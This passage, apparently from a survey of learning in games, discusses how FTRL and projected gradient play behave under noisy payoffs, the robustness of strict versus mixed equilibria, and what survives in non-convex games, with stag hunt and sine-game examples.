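Lotidis and colleagues prove that the average Fenchel coupling grows without bound under FTRL with a constant step in games where (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is zero for all profiles x and y. The proof assumes that the regulariser's curvature is bounded, as it is for ½‖z‖² on the whole space. In their simulations with actions limited to a square and an entropy regulariser, play drifted to the edges. Many monotone games pull players towards equilibrium only in some directions. Lotidis and colleagues expect play to wander in the other directions, but leave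 a precise result to future work.

### Strict and mixed equilibria in finite games

In a finite game, a strict equilibrium is always robust. Each player puts all its probability on one action, which is a corner of its set of mixed strategies, and switching to any other action would lower its payoff by a fixed margin. In the stag hunt from the discussion of learning automata, a player who deviates alone loses 2 at (A, A) and 3 at (B, B). The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose A with probability 0.6. If the payoff for choosing A rises by 0.1 for both players, whatever the other does, this equilibrium moves to 0.58, while the two strict equilibria stay where they are.

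*On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) studies a continuous-time form of FTRL for finite games. Each player adds up the noisy payoffs it observes for each of its actions and plays a smoothed best response to the totals. Strict equilibria attract nearby play with high probability at any noise level, because their steady payoff advantage eventually outweighs the accumulated noise. Conversely, any profile to which play converges with positive probability is a Nash equilibrium. Equilibria that mix all actions are not rest points, since noise keeps changing the totals.

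Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and others proved in 2020 that under FTRL without noise in continuous time, a point is stable and attracts nearby play exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Lotidis and colleagues credit Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) with extending this equivalence to noisy learning in discrete time.

Bravo and Mertikopoulos show that in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium at any noise level if the players gradually reduce the weight they give to their payoff totals. Reducing this weight in proportion to 1/√t also gives the best bound on regret, but it slows convergence to strict equilibria, which is fastest with a large constant weight.

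Random shocks to payoffs can have a different effect from errors in measuring them. In evolutionary models, such shocks change how fast each strategy spreads, and results of Hofbauer and Imhof imply that stability depends on a modified game in which each strategy's payoff is lower by half the variance of its shocks. In the stag hunt, (A, A) stops being an equilibrium of the modified game if the variance of A's shocks exceeds that of B's by more than 4.

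### How much survives without convexity

The theorem on robust equilibria applies fully to games with non-convex costs, but a robust equilibrium there may be only a local Nash equilibrium, like (0, 0) in the corner game, whereas in a finite game it is always a Nash equilibrium. Noisy players can stay at such a local equilibrium forever, even though one of them would gain by a large move.

Many non-convex games also have no robust equilibrium. The chase game has no local Nash equilibrium. The sine game has only one Nash equilibrium, which is interior, and players with a constant step can at best stay close to it.

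The concentration theorems assume strong monotonicity, which makes every cost convex. Yet the bound on the return time uses only F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ μ‖x − x*‖², which is strong variational stability, and the sine game satisfies this with μ = 0.69. For projected gradient play in the sine game with noise of standard deviation σ in each slope, the mean squared distance D from the origin becomes at most

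(1 − 2γμ + 66γ²)D + 2γ²σ²

after one round, because ‖F(x)‖² is never more than 66‖x‖². With γ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the long-run root-mean-square distance is therefore at most 0.17. The curvature at the origin suggests that it is really about 0.04.

No such bound is available when a game has several separate equilibria. For example, suppose one player on [−2, 2] has cost (x² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1. Under projected gradient play with a constant step and normal noise, a single large error can move the player from either minimum to the other, so it switches between them forever, though the waits between switches can be extremely long. Lotidis and colleagues note that FTRL can also move between separate sets of equilibria indefinitely, and that the time it spends near each can be calculated only in very special cases. At a robust corner, however, the totals under FTRL keep falling,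 so the longer play has been there, the larger the error needed to move it away.
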